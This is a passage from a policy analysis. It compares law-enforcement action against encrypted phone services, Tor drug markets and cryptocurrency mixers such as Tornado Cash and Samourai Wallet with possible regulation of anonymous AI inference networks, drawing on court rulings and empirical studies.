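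The FBI went further with Anom, another encrypted phone service, which it ran secretly through an informant. Every Anom message carried a hidden key that let police decrypt a copy. Clipper would have done much the same thing openly. Criminals recommended Anom to one another for nearly three years because they believed it was private.

| | EncroChat | Anom |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the service | A private company | The FBI, through an informant |
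| How police got the messages | Malware on the phones | A hidden key attached to each message |
| Size | More than 60,000 users | About 12,000 devices |
| Material collected | 115 million conversations | 27 million messages |
| Arrests | 6,558 by June 2023 | More than 800 by June 2021 |

The EncroChat total is about one arrest for every nine users, though some of those arrested probably never had an EncroChat phone. The arrest figures come from the police agencies and don't show how many arrests led to convictions.

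Defendants in several countries challenged the evidence, mostly without success. England's Court of Appeal allowed EncroChat messages in 2021 because the malware had copied them from storage rather than intercepting them in transit, which would have made them inadmissible under English law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that prosecutors could request messages that French police had already collected. But it also told national courts to disregard evidence that defendants cannot effectively challenge and that is likely to decisively influence the verdict. Germany's highest criminal court accepted Anom messages in January 2025, and in October Australia's High Court upheld a law confirming that police had collected them lawfully.

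Both methods could work against some inference networks. Darkbloom's program updates itself, which gives whoever controls the updates a way into every Mac that runs it. On networks with sealed hardware, attestation might expose a secret change to the code, but it would not expose a gateway that read prompts before passing them on. The police could run such a gateway.

Anom only carried messages that criminals had written, but a police-run gateway would have to give them useful answers to keep their business. Officers who let a hacker obtain a working attack to identify him might be responsible for some of the damage. They could make the model refuse the worst requests, but the hacker might then go elsewhere.

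### Where inference differs from encryption

Encryption needs almost no computing power. Encrypting an answer of 5,000 tokens, or about 20,000 characters, takes perhaps 400,000 basic operations. Producing that answer with a model that has 37 billion active weights takes 3.7 × 10^14 operations, nearly a billion times as many. Any phone can encrypt the answer, but running a large model takes scarcer equipment, so the government can act on more suppliers than it could with PGP. This advantage shrinks as models that fit on household computers improve.

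Encryption and inference also have different purposes. Encryption protects information that its user already has, but inference can give a user a new ability, such as a working attack on Firefox. This strengthens the case for government action. A requirement that officials be able to read prompts on sealed machines would still be built-in access of the kind that "Keys Under Doormats" criticizes. The paper's objections have much less force against an order to stop running a particular model or to cut off a particular customer, because obeying such an order does not require decrypting anything.

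Nobody can recall published weights or published code, but weights lose their value faster. A sound encryption program from the 1990s can still protect a message today, whereas a language model from 2023 is of little use to a serious attacker. The failure to stop PGP's release therefore mattered for decades, but a government that fails to stop the release of one model may still affect what anonymous networks can do two years later, if it can influence the next releases.

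Governance is easier because only a few companies develop the strongest models. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings.

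### Whether weights are speech

If publishing code is speech, publishing weights may be too, which would make it hard for the US government to restrict open-weight models. But the reasoning in *Bernstein* fits weights poorly. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people read source code to learn how a program works. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, although researchers study them with special tools and publish them partly to share their results. The court also stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). One of the two judges in the majority saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code often isn't expressive speech, according to the Internet Library.

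A later case suggests that a court could treat weights as speech and still allow restrictions. In 2001 another federal appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program could do rather than any idea it expressed. Such a restriction must serve an important public interest without limiting much more speech than necessary. A ban on publishing models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests would be more likely to meet that standard than a license requirement for all weights.

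The procedure would also matter. Under the rules that Bernstein challenged, officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not appeal to a court. A law with clear criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal would avoid much of what troubled the judges. The Biden administration avoided the question in its January 2025 export rule, which covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The next administration rescinded the rule that May.

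Running a model is further from speech than publishing one. Requiring a company to have a license before it rents out machines regulates a business, as rules for telephone companies do. But a law that bans model output on certain subjects is more likely to violate the First Amendment, since users have their own right to receive information. Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech.

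All of this is American law, which has little power over Chinese labs. A US law could still apply to American websites that distribute their models, such as Hugging Face, and the companies that run those websites could then raise the free-speech claim themselves.

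## What police action against Tor and its markets shows

Tor is a free network for anonymous browsing. It resembles an anonymous inference network more closely than encryption does, because it works only if other people run machines for it. Volunteers run several thousand of these machines, called relays. Since the first large drug market opened on Tor in 2011, police have pursued people who run Tor sites, people who visit them and some relay volunteers. A few governments have tried to block the whole network.

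### How Tor hides a website and its visitors

Normally a website receives each visitor's internet address, and the visitor's internet provider can see which site they visit. Tor sends the traffic through three relays, wrapped in a layer of encryption for each. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the data next. Whoever runs the first relay can see the user's address but not the destination, and whoever runs the last can see the destination but not the user's address. A hidden service is a website that also uses relays to hide its location. The site and the visitor each build a chain of relays to a meeting point, so neither reveals its address to the other. Dark web markets are hidden services that take payment in cryptocurrency.

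### The people who run the sites

Silk Road, the first successful market on Tor, ran from February 2011 until the FBI shut it down in October 2013. An investigator identified its founder, Ross Ulbricht, partly by tracing old forum posts promoting the site to an account linked to an email address containing his name. The FBI said it found the server through a badly configured login page, though some outside experts doubted this. Ulbricht received a life sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

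The founder of AlphaBay, a much larger market, made a similar mistake. His personal email address appeared in messages that the site sent to new users. Thai police arrested him in July 2017, when AlphaBay had more than 40,000 sellers and 200,000 buyers, according to the US government.

Dutch police were meanwhile running a rival market, Hansa. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) describes how a tip about the location of Hansa's server led, after a year's investigation, to the arrest of its administrators in Germany. The police copied the seized servers and operated the market for 27 days. They turned off encryption of private messages, which let them read the street addresses buyers sent to sellers. The FBI kept quiet about its part in AlphaBay's disappearance, so many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa without knowing the police ran it.

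The largest recent case is Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in total sales, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). Spanish police arrested its alleged administrator in Barcelona in June 2025. The Record reports that investigators had spent years tracing payments, analyzing digital evidence and working out how the site was built. Euronews' *Alleged operator of major darknet drugs platform charged in Germany* (2026) describes charges in August 2025 against a man arrested at the same place and time.

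In March 2026, an operation led by Germany shut down more than 373,000 dark web sites that advertised child abuse material or were linked to fraud (Digital Watch, *Europol-backed operation shuts down thousands of dark web fraud sites*). One person can run many such sites, so the total is a poor guide to how many criminals the operation stopped.

Most of these investigations succeeded because of human error, payments or a server that police found. Attacks on Tor's anonymity are rarer. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran relays that exploited a flaw in Tor to identify users and hidden services. The FBI obtained some of their results by subpoena, and a judge later confirmed that these had helped identify a staff member of Silk Road 2.0, the successor to the original Silk Road. Tor's developers removed the relays and fixed the flaw within months.

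In September 2024, the German broadcaster ARD reported that police had used a different kind of attack while investigating Boystown, a child abuse site. They had monitored Tor relays for long periods and compared the timing of traffic to and from a suspect's chat program, which led them to the first relay he was using. A court then ordered a phone company to identify which of its customers had connected to that relay. The Tor Project replied that the suspect seemed to have used old software without a newer protection against this attack. Some risk from timing remains even with current software because Tor keeps delays short, but the method took a lot of work to find one man.

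### The people who visit them

The FBI seized the server of Playpen, another child abuse site, in February 2015, after a foreign police force noticed that a configuration error exposed the server's address. The FBI kept the site online for 13 days and used it to send visitors' computers malware that reported their real internet addresses. It collected addresses in about 120 countries under a single warrant. By May 2017 the FBI counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 elsewhere.

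A magistrate judge in Virginia signed that warrant, although federal rules at the time mostly limited such judges to searches in their own district. Several trial courts threw out the evidence, but appeals courts generally allowed it, even where they found the warrant invalid, because the agents had relied on it in good faith. A rule change in December 2016 let judges authorize remote searches of computers whose location the user has hidden. Defendants had more success when they asked to examine the malware. In one case, when the FBI refused to reveal the full code, the judge excluded the evidence and prosecutors dropped the charges.

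Records on a seized server are more likely to expose drug buyers and sellers. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, says one German seizure produced a "trove of evidence" that led to 150 arrests across Europe and the United States. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested* reports that Operation RapTor in 2025 led to 270 more, based on intelligence from four markets that had already closed.

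Its successor, Operation TorNado, ran until October 2026 and led to 354 arrests. Police pursued people who had traded on Archetyp and four other defunct markets, and Europol's analysts traced their payments (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). The FBI linked two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a seller in North Carolina (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*).

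A user's past purchases can therefore put them at risk for years after a market closes. The risk to any one person is still low. Even if all 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be about 1 in 1,700 of its users, though police say they focus on the bigger dealers.

### The volunteers who run relays

Volunteers who run exit relays, the last relays in a chain, take the greatest legal risk. If someone commits a crime through Tor, the victim's records show the exit relay's address, and police may assume the relay's owner is the culprit.

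In 2012 Austrian police raided the home of William Weber, who ran Tor exit relays. In 2014 a court in Graz convicted him of helping to distribute child abuse images that had passed through a relay and gave him a suspended sentence. Chat messages in which he seemed to recommend Tor for such material counted against him, so the case doesn't show that running a relay alone was a crime. In 2017 Russian police arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher who ran a relay, over posts calling for violent protest that came from the relay's address. He spent months in jail and under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case in 2018.

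In June 2018, German police searched the homes of board members of Zwiebelfreunde, a group that supports Tor relays. The group was a witness in the case, not a suspect, and a Munich court later ruled the searches unlawful. In August 2024, police searched the registered address of another German group, Artikel 5, which then called a members' meeting to decide its future.

Raids like these can frighten volunteers into quitting, but convictions have been very rare. EU law generally protects a service that only passes on other people's data without choosing the recipient or changing the content. Relays are also easy to replace, since a small one can run on a server rented for a few dollars a month.

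### Countries that block the network

Tor publishes a list of its relays so that users' software can find them, and a government can have internet providers block every address on the list. China did this in 2009. Tor's developers responded with bridges, which are relays that don't appear on the public list, and with software that disguises the traffic. China's filtering system then began connecting to suspected bridges as a Tor user would and blocking those that responded. Tor's own statistics have generally shown only a few thousand daily users in China, where about a billion people are online.

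Russia began blocking Tor in December 2021, when the Tor Project counted more than 300,000 daily users there, about 15 percent of its total. Many switched to bridges. Blocking has discouraged casual users in both countries, but people with enough skill or patience can often still connect.

No Western government has seriously tried to close Tor. The US Navy's research laboratory developed Tor's original technology, and the US government has long been one of the Tor Project's main funders, partly because Tor helps people in countries such as China and Russia get around censorship. Tor also relies on a handful of directory servers, run by known volunteers, to agree on the list of relays, and governments that wanted to disrupt the network could start with those servers. Tor's survival is weak evidence for the fifth premise because it shows that the network can withstand police action against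 its users, but not that it could withstand a joint effort to shut it down.

### What closing a market does to trade

In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) measured sales on 16 markets between 2013 and 2015. The largest markets required buyers to leave a review, so they counted each review as one purchase at the listed price. This gives a minimum for total sales, because a buyer who ordered several items left only one review.

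Markets were often offline, so each visit missed some reviews. To estimate the total, the researchers used a method that biologists use to count animals. In its simplest form:

estimated total = (reviews found on visit 1 × reviews found on visit 2) ÷ reviews found on both

If the first visit finds 600 reviews and the second finds 500, with 300 in common, the estimated total is 1,000 reviews. A single visit to Agora, one of the largest markets, usually found less than half of its reviews, but ten or more visits could find about 90 percent.

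Silk Road was selling about $300,000 of goods a day in early 2013. After it closed, two competitors seem to have made up for the lost sales, and then they closed too. Silk Road 2.0 was online by early November, with undercover officers among its staff. By late January 2014, less than four months after the first Silk Road closed, total sales were far above their earlier level.

Police closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets in Operation Onymous in November 2014. Total sales fell, but within weeks they had returned to more than half their previous level. Dishonest owners threatened markets more than police did. Of the 35 markets that Soska and Christin visited, police had seized seven by the end of the study, while 14 had closed in known or suspected frauds in which the owners kept their customers' money.

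Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) examined Operation Onymous in more detail in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* They followed five markets, including three that police closed, for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Reviews, their measure of sales, fell for nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, then rebounded to well above the old level. Drug prices didn't rise, though dealers would normally charge more if they expected a much greater risk of arrest.

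Many dealers nonetheless seemed to disappear. The table shows the share of dealers who were selling on Agora or Evolution, the two surviving markets, after the operation.

| Where the dealer had been selling | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on markets that survived | 75% | 81% |
| On both kinds | 86% | 89% |

Some of the missing dealers may have changed their names, moved to smaller markets or gone back to selling on the street. The data came from an independent researcher's irregular and incomplete copies of the sites, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni looked at trends instead of running formal statistical tests. Both studies also covered a period when these markets were growing fast, so sales might have been higher without the takedowns. Neither study estimates by how much.

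### Whether distrust lasts longer than the closure

Soska and Christin found that after a takedown or large fraud, buyers shifted toward cannabis, which usually carries lighter penalties than other drugs. The usual mix of products returned after two to three months, which they took as a sign that confidence had recovered.

The Hansa operation may have had a longer effect because the police announced that they had been watching everyone. Van Wegberg and Verburgh studied the 220 sellers who joined Dream Market, the next market leader, in July and August 2017. About half had previously sold on AlphaBay alone, 8 percent on both AlphaBay and Hansa, and only 2 percent on Hansa alone. The remaining 40 percent had no traceable history. After Hansa closed, the number of these apparently new sellers kept rising, while arrivals from Hansa nearly stopped.

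Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many Hansa sellers had started over under new names, losing the reviews that attract buyers. But Hansa was a small market, which could explain why so few known sellers came from it, and some of the sellers who appeared new may have been new. The study covered only about six weeks after Hansa closed.

*Dark Web Marketplaces Dissolve Post-AlphaBay, Hansa Takedown* (Sheridan, 2018) reports that the security firm Digital Shadows thought the marketplace model was still in decline a year later, with criminals moving to small forums and private chats. Another firm, Trend Micro, found widespread fear of police surveillance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web*. In 2026 Europol reported that markets were closing sooner and that mistrust was widespread. However, frauds by market owners also cause mistrust, and Europol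 is partly judging its own work.

Trade recovered quickly again after Archetyp closed in June 2025. Abacus, a competitor, had its best month, with $6.3 million in sales, then vanished with its customers' money, according to TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had almost 64,000 by the end of November. Listings are a poor measure of sales, though. On one market that Soska and Christin studied, average daily sales per listing fell from $85 to $19 in about two months as new sellers joined.

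Sellers also carry their reputations from one market to another. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime says Archetyp encouraged sellers to post messages signed with the cryptographic key they had used elsewhere, so that buyers could recognize them. Closing a market therefore does less damage, but the shared key also gives police a way to link a seller's accounts.

Arrests may discourage sellers more than closures do. *Shedding Light on the Dark* found that arrests deterred other sellers, especially small ones, even outside the countries where the arrested people could be prosecuted. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline, found that a global takedown had only limited effects because new sites could appear within hours or days. But it also noted that these services had become less popular over the years and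 that people saw them as riskier. These businesses differ from drug markets, but in both, repeated pressure seems to have changed people's behavior even though closing individual sites did not end the trade.

### Differences that matter for inference

A seller on a drug market has to advertise to strangers and mail a package, and the buyer has to provide an address. An undercover officer can therefore place an order, and police may identify thousands of customers from a seized server. A person who asks a model for help with malware doesn't have to rely on a seller's reputation and receives nothing in the mail. Police could still seize a gateway's account and payment records, but a network with sealed hardware and private payments would leave them much less to find. Most of the arrests in operations such as TorNado depended on the kind of evidence that such a network avoids creating.

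Police would find it easier to pressure the people who supply the machines. At $2 an hour for each data-center card, the five cards needed to hold GLM-5.3 in memory cost about $7,200 a month, and the 18 needed for Kimi K3 cost about $26,000. Few volunteers would pay that much without expecting income. Such an operator depends on a data center, a supplier and probably a bank, and police could press any of them to cut the operator off. A network that lost 20 of these operators might struggle to serve its customers, whereas losing 20 small relays would hardly affect Tor. Owners of idle Macs are more like Tor's volunteers than like these operators.

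Node operators may also have weaker legal protection than relay operators. A relay passes on data that somebody else wrote, but an inference node produces the answer, so a court could decide that the EU's protection for services that only pass on data doesn't cover it. An operator who can't read the prompts would have a good argument against being punished for one user's crime, but a weaker one against an order to stop running a particular model.

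If police ran a node or gateway to read prompts, announcing it afterward might scare other users away, as the Hansa operation may have done. But users who switched networks would lose little because, unlike Hansa sellers, they have no reputation to protect.

If police closed an inference network, its users could move elsewhere even faster than users of a closed drug market do. A new drug market has to attract buyers and sellers at the same time, while someone who wants an answer from an open-weight model needs only one working machine. Only big customers would have to wait for someone to replace the lost computing power.

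## What sanctions and prosecutions of mixing services show

Most blockchains publish every payment, so anyone who knows who owns a wallet can see everything it sends and receives. A mixer hides where coins came from by pooling many people's coins and paying out different ones. Some mixers are businesses with an owner and a server, while others are programs that nobody can switch off, including the people who wrote them. Governments have acted against both kinds, which makes mixers the closest precedent for the fifth premise.

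### Mixers that hold the money

A customer of a custodial mixer sends it coins and later receives other coins, minus a fee. In between, the operator holds the money and can match deposits to withdrawals. Police have had success against these services once they identified the operator or found the servers.

| Mixer | Years | Approximate amount mixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 2014–2017 | 350,000 bitcoin | Larry Harmon pleaded guilty and got three years in prison |
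| Bitcoin Fog | 2011–2021 | 1.2 million bitcoin | A jury convicted Roman Sterlingov, who got twelve and a half years |
| ChipMixer | 2017–2023 | $3 billion | Police seized its servers and about $46 million; the alleged operator, in Vietnam, faces US charges |

Harmon testified against Sterlingov, whom investigators had found partly by tracing payments for Bitcoin Fog's web address back to 2011. Sterlingov said he had only been a customer. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence against him reliable enough.

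Closing a service did not always stop the people running it. The US Treasury sanctioned a mixer called Blender in May 2022, and a similar one called Sinbad opened that autumn. Police seized Sinbad in November 2023, and US prosecutors later charged three Russians with running both. United Nations sanctions monitors reported that North Korean hackers who had used Sinbad before the seizure sent $147.5 million through Tornado Cash in March 2024. Tornado Cash had no server that police could seize.

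### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain that run whenever somebody sends them a valid instruction. Its main pools each accept one fixed amount: 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, Ethereum's currency. A user goes through three steps:

1. The user's software creates a secret and deposits the fixed amount together with a scrambled version of that secret.
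2. The user waits while other people deposit and withdraw the same amount.
3. The software sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which. The contract then pays a new wallet.

If a pool holds 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer with no other clues has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a withdrawal to its depositor. Users often give clues, for instance by withdrawing to a wallet they have used before.

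In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools. Holders of a token called TORN still voted on other parts of the project. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of that voting system, but this didn't give the attacker control of the pools.

### The sanctions and the Van Loon ruling

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury banned Americans from dealing with the mixer Tornado Cash. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, the Treasury said criminals had used it to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea. A Dutch court later counted $2.2 billion of criminal money, so the Treasury's figure probably included a lot of lawful deposits.

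Companies reacted at once. The project's website went offline, and GitHub, where programmers share code, removed the source code and suspended developers' accounts. Some exchanges blocked transfers involving the mixer. GitHub restored the code in September after the Treasury said Americans could still publish and discuss it. The mixer's pools kept running the whole time.

Six users sued the Treasury. A Texas judge ruled against them in August 2023, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions rested on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own and keep others from using. It concluded that the pools were not property because nobody could keep anyone out of them. North Korean hackers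 could use them as easily after the sanctions as before.

The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which count as property under its rules. The court answered that a contract needs a second party, and that the pools were tools people used, not a service somebody performed. It acknowledged that criminals' use of such code is a problem but left it to Congress to change the law.

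The ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could change, but in March 2025 the Treasury removed all of Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. The next month, the Texas court permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. The reasoning would be little help to a network with a company, a server or an editable registry, because those have owners.

### The cases against Pertsev and Storm

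Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of Tornado Cash's three founders, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the judiciary's own summary, explains that the court held the founders responsible for what Tornado Cash did because the tool itself carried out the concealment and worked as they had designed it. Pertsev said the design made it impossible for him to prevent abuse, but the court replied that he should have built in a way to act against it if he had wanted one.

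His knowledge also counted against him. He had been in chat groups that discussed thefts and the arrival of stolen coins in the mixer, yet he kept improving its anonymity. The thieves who took $625 million from the online game Axie Infinity deposited almost $450 million of it in Tornado Cash.

Pertsev has appealed. According to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, his lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who cannot change a program should be responsible forever for what strangers do with it. The fund campaigns for crypto developers and contributed to an expert opinion for the defense. Her question is a good objection to holding him responsible for the years after 2020, but it is less persuasive about the founders' decision to give up control, since they knew by then what mixers were used for.

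Another dispute is over the website, which the developers could still change. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preliminary hearing from an attendee's account. Prosecutors had said most transactions went through the website. The defense objected that this claim rested on 123 records from one week, all from a single relayer, a service that submits withdrawals for users. Even if the claim is right, people could have bypassed a website that screened them. Pertsev left detention in early 2025, and by mid-2026 his appeal had no hearing date, though the moderator of a panel with de Boer hoped for one in 2027.

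DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling* reported one day after the American ruling in *Van Loon* that a lawyer for Pertsev was considering using parts of it. A Dutch court doesn't have to follow an American one, and the court in *Van Loon* interpreted a sanctions law, not the crime of money laundering.

In the United States, prosecutors charged another founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The judge refused to dismiss the case before trial, holding that a business can transmit money without controlling it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him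 on the undecided charges. *Van Loon* freed the code from sanctions but did not protect the people who had promoted it and run its website.

### Samourai Wallet, a mixer with a coordinator

Samourai Wallet's users kept their own bitcoin keys, so it was not a custodial mixer, but its mixing feature, Whirlpool, did not run by itself. It needed a server to bring users together and arrange a joint transaction. Typically, five equal amounts went in and five came out, so an outsider could not tell whose was whose. Samourai never held the money, just as Darkbloom's coordinator never holds the prompts in readable form.

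In April 2024 police arrested the founders, Keonne Rodriguez in the United States and William Hill in Portugal, on US charges. US authorities had the servers seized, and Whirlpool stopped operating. Both men pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business that handled criminal money. In November 2025 Rodriguez was sentenced to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. Prosecutors had evidence, including messages inviting hackers to use the service, that the founders wanted criminal customers.

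The company that coordinated mixing for Wasabi Wallet, a rival of Samourai, closed its server within weeks of the arrests. Other people then set up coordinators for Wasabi's users, and an anonymous group later released its own version of Samourai's software. Arrests can shut down a coordinator quickly, but if the software is public, somebody else can start another one.

The case also exposed a disagreement inside the government. Staff at FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, had told the prosecutors in 2023 that FinCEN's own guidance suggested Samourai did not need a license, because it did not take custody of users' funds. Prosecutors went ahead under a different part of the statute, which covers transmitting money known to be criminal.

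US policy has since become friendlier to developers. In an April 2025 memo, the Justice Department told prosecutors to stop targeting mixers for what their users do. In a speech that August, an official said the department would not bring new charges of knowingly transmitting criminal money against developers of truly decentralized software that takes no custody of users' assets, unless there was evidence of criminal intent. The version of the CLARITY Act that the House passed in July 2025 would create some statutory protection for developers who don't control customers' funds. Prosecutors can ignore or rewrite a policy much more easily than a statute, and neither the memo nor the speech protected Storm, Rodriguez or Hill.

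In 2023, FinCEN instead proposed labeling international crypto mixing a class of transactions "of primary money laundering concern", according to GRIP's *FinCEN targets international crypto mixers as money-laundering havens*. Exchanges and banks would have had to report transfers connected to a mixer, even if it had no operator. FinCEN has since withdrawn the proposal.

### What happened to deposits

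The most thorough study of the sanctions is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), by current and former economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It compares weekly use of the ether pools before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
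| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |

The study compares use before and after the sanctions, without a similar unsanctioned mixer as a control. Crypto prices had fallen sharply that year, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But use dropped abruptly in August, and the price of TORN, which had been rising until the day before the sanctions, fell 60 percent within days. The sanctions probably caused most of the decline, though the study can't separate the effect of the legal ban from that of the loss of the website or the exchanges' refusals.

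An earlier paper, *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), similarly found that daily deposits fell about 83 percent after the sanctions. In the first eight weeks, 487 addresses still deposited $62.6 million, and only 75 had deposited before. Some of the other 412 probably belonged to old users with new wallets. The average was about $128,000 per address, so much of the remaining money came from people or groups moving large sums.

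Brownworth and colleagues also report that most pools recovered in size, which matters because a larger pool makes each user harder to identify. After an initial rush to withdraw, the two smaller pools returned to their earlier levels. But the comparison overstates the recovery, because the "before" average includes the early months when the pools were almost empty. After the sanctions, withdrawals exceeded deposits by 34 a week, based on the study's weekly averages, for a net loss of about 2,500 deposits over 73 weeks.

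*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025 and found no rebound in use after the sanctions were lifted in March. Three months is a short time, however, and Storm was about to go on trial. Users may also have found other tools by then.

### Why 89 percent of block builders were not enough

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds every 12 seconds. Specialized companies called builders assemble most blocks. If all of them left these transactions out, the mixer would stop working, although its code would still be on Ethereum.

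Most builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year. In late August 2023, just after the Texas judge upheld the sanctions, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped. Brownworth and colleagues take this as evidence that legal clarity affects whether companies cooperate. Titan, which built about a tenth of all blocks, then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still processed.

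That sounds close to a shutdown, but users would barely have noticed. If a share *s* of blocks excludes a transaction, and the others come at random, then

average wait = 12 seconds ÷ (1 − *s*)

At 89 percent, the average wait is under two minutes, and only about 1 transaction in 300 waits more than ten minutes. At 99 percent, the average would still be only 20 minutes. Brownworth and colleagues call the system's resistance to censorship fragile because it relied so heavily on Titan. That is fair, but to overcome that resistance, the government would have had to persuade nearly every builder, including the small ones, to cooperate, and it would have had to keep new ones from entering.

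Cooperation also weakened with distance from the user, with users reacting most strongly and builders less. Of the validators that choose between finished blocks, the two largest kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never accepted them. None of the thousands of computers that store the ledger seems to have rejected such blocks. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, so builders weren't including the transactions to earn more. Brownworth and colleagues suggest philosophical motives, but some companies may simply not have bothered to filter.

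### Fewer honest users, higher costs for thieves

The sanctions drove away many of the people whose deposits hid the stolen ones, although the code kept running. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 honest deposits and 500 stolen ones. An exchange that receives a withdrawal from the pool has a one in three chance of receiving stolen money. If three-quarters of the honest users leave and the thieves stay, the chance rises to two in three, and the exchange has a much better reason to refuse every withdrawal.

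This also hurts honest users who stay, since they now look more like thieves. It makes laundering slower and more expensive, too. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* reports that after the sanctions, more than 85 percent of the ether withdrawn passed through intermediate wallets before reaching an exchange or similar service. Extra wallets cost little, but each transfer leaves another public record for investigators.

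The North Korean group's return in 2024 shows the limit of this pressure. A thief with $147.5 million can tolerate high fees and long delays, and has less to fear from American law than an ordinary customer. The sanctions therefore seem to have deterred ordinary customers, who worried the Treasury least.

Encryption hides a prompt on a sealed machine however many customers an inference network has, but hiding who paid requires a large group of depositors. In this respect, zkAPI's shared vault is close to a Tornado Cash pool. Legal threats could reduce the number of depositors and so make payers easier to identify, even if nobody breaks the cryptography.

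### Machines that someone has to pay for

Tornado Cash survived its developers' arrests because it needed almost no computing capacity. If each deposit or withdrawal took a thirtieth of a block, the 648 made in an average week after the sanctions would fill about 22 of Ethereum's 50,400 weekly blocks. Thousands of computers were already running Ethereum for other reasons and had room for these transactions. Titan, a block builder, could process all those that other builders refused at negligible cost.

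Inference capacity works differently. Suppose 100 operators each run one copy of GLM-5.3 on rented cards at about $7,200 a month, and 89 of them stop after a government threat. The other 11 can't absorb the lost work, so the network loses 89 percent of its capacity until somebody pays for more machines. Higher prices might attract new operators, but they would know that the threat had made the old ones leave.

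This makes Hu and Rong's comparison between Tornado Cash and self-funding AI agents less convincing. Each copy of such an agent runs only while somebody keeps a machine powered for it.

Eleven copies of a strong model are still more than one hacker needs, just as one builder was enough for the mixer's users. Pressure on operators would therefore mostly limit people who want a lot of computing power.

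### Which legal theories could reach an inference network

None of the mixer convictions applies directly to running AI models, because all of them were for moving money. Samourai's founders and Storm broke, or allegedly broke, a law that requires a license to transmit funds. No comparable US law requires a license to run a model for somebody else, so a prosecutor would need another legal theory or a legislature would have to pass such a law.

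| Target | Closest mixer precedent | Possible legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway or coordinator | Samourai's server | A new license or a duty to cut off customers | No such inference law yet |
| Node operator | Ethereum builders | Sanctions on customers, or an order to stop running a model | The operator may not know whom it serves |
| Author who also runs part of the service | Storm | Knowingly assisting a crime | Proving knowledge and intent |
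| Author who only publishes software | Pertsev | Responsibility for leaving out controls | The Dutch appeal, and free-speech law in the US |
| Code nobody can change | Tornado Cash pools | Sanctions on property | *Van Loon* |

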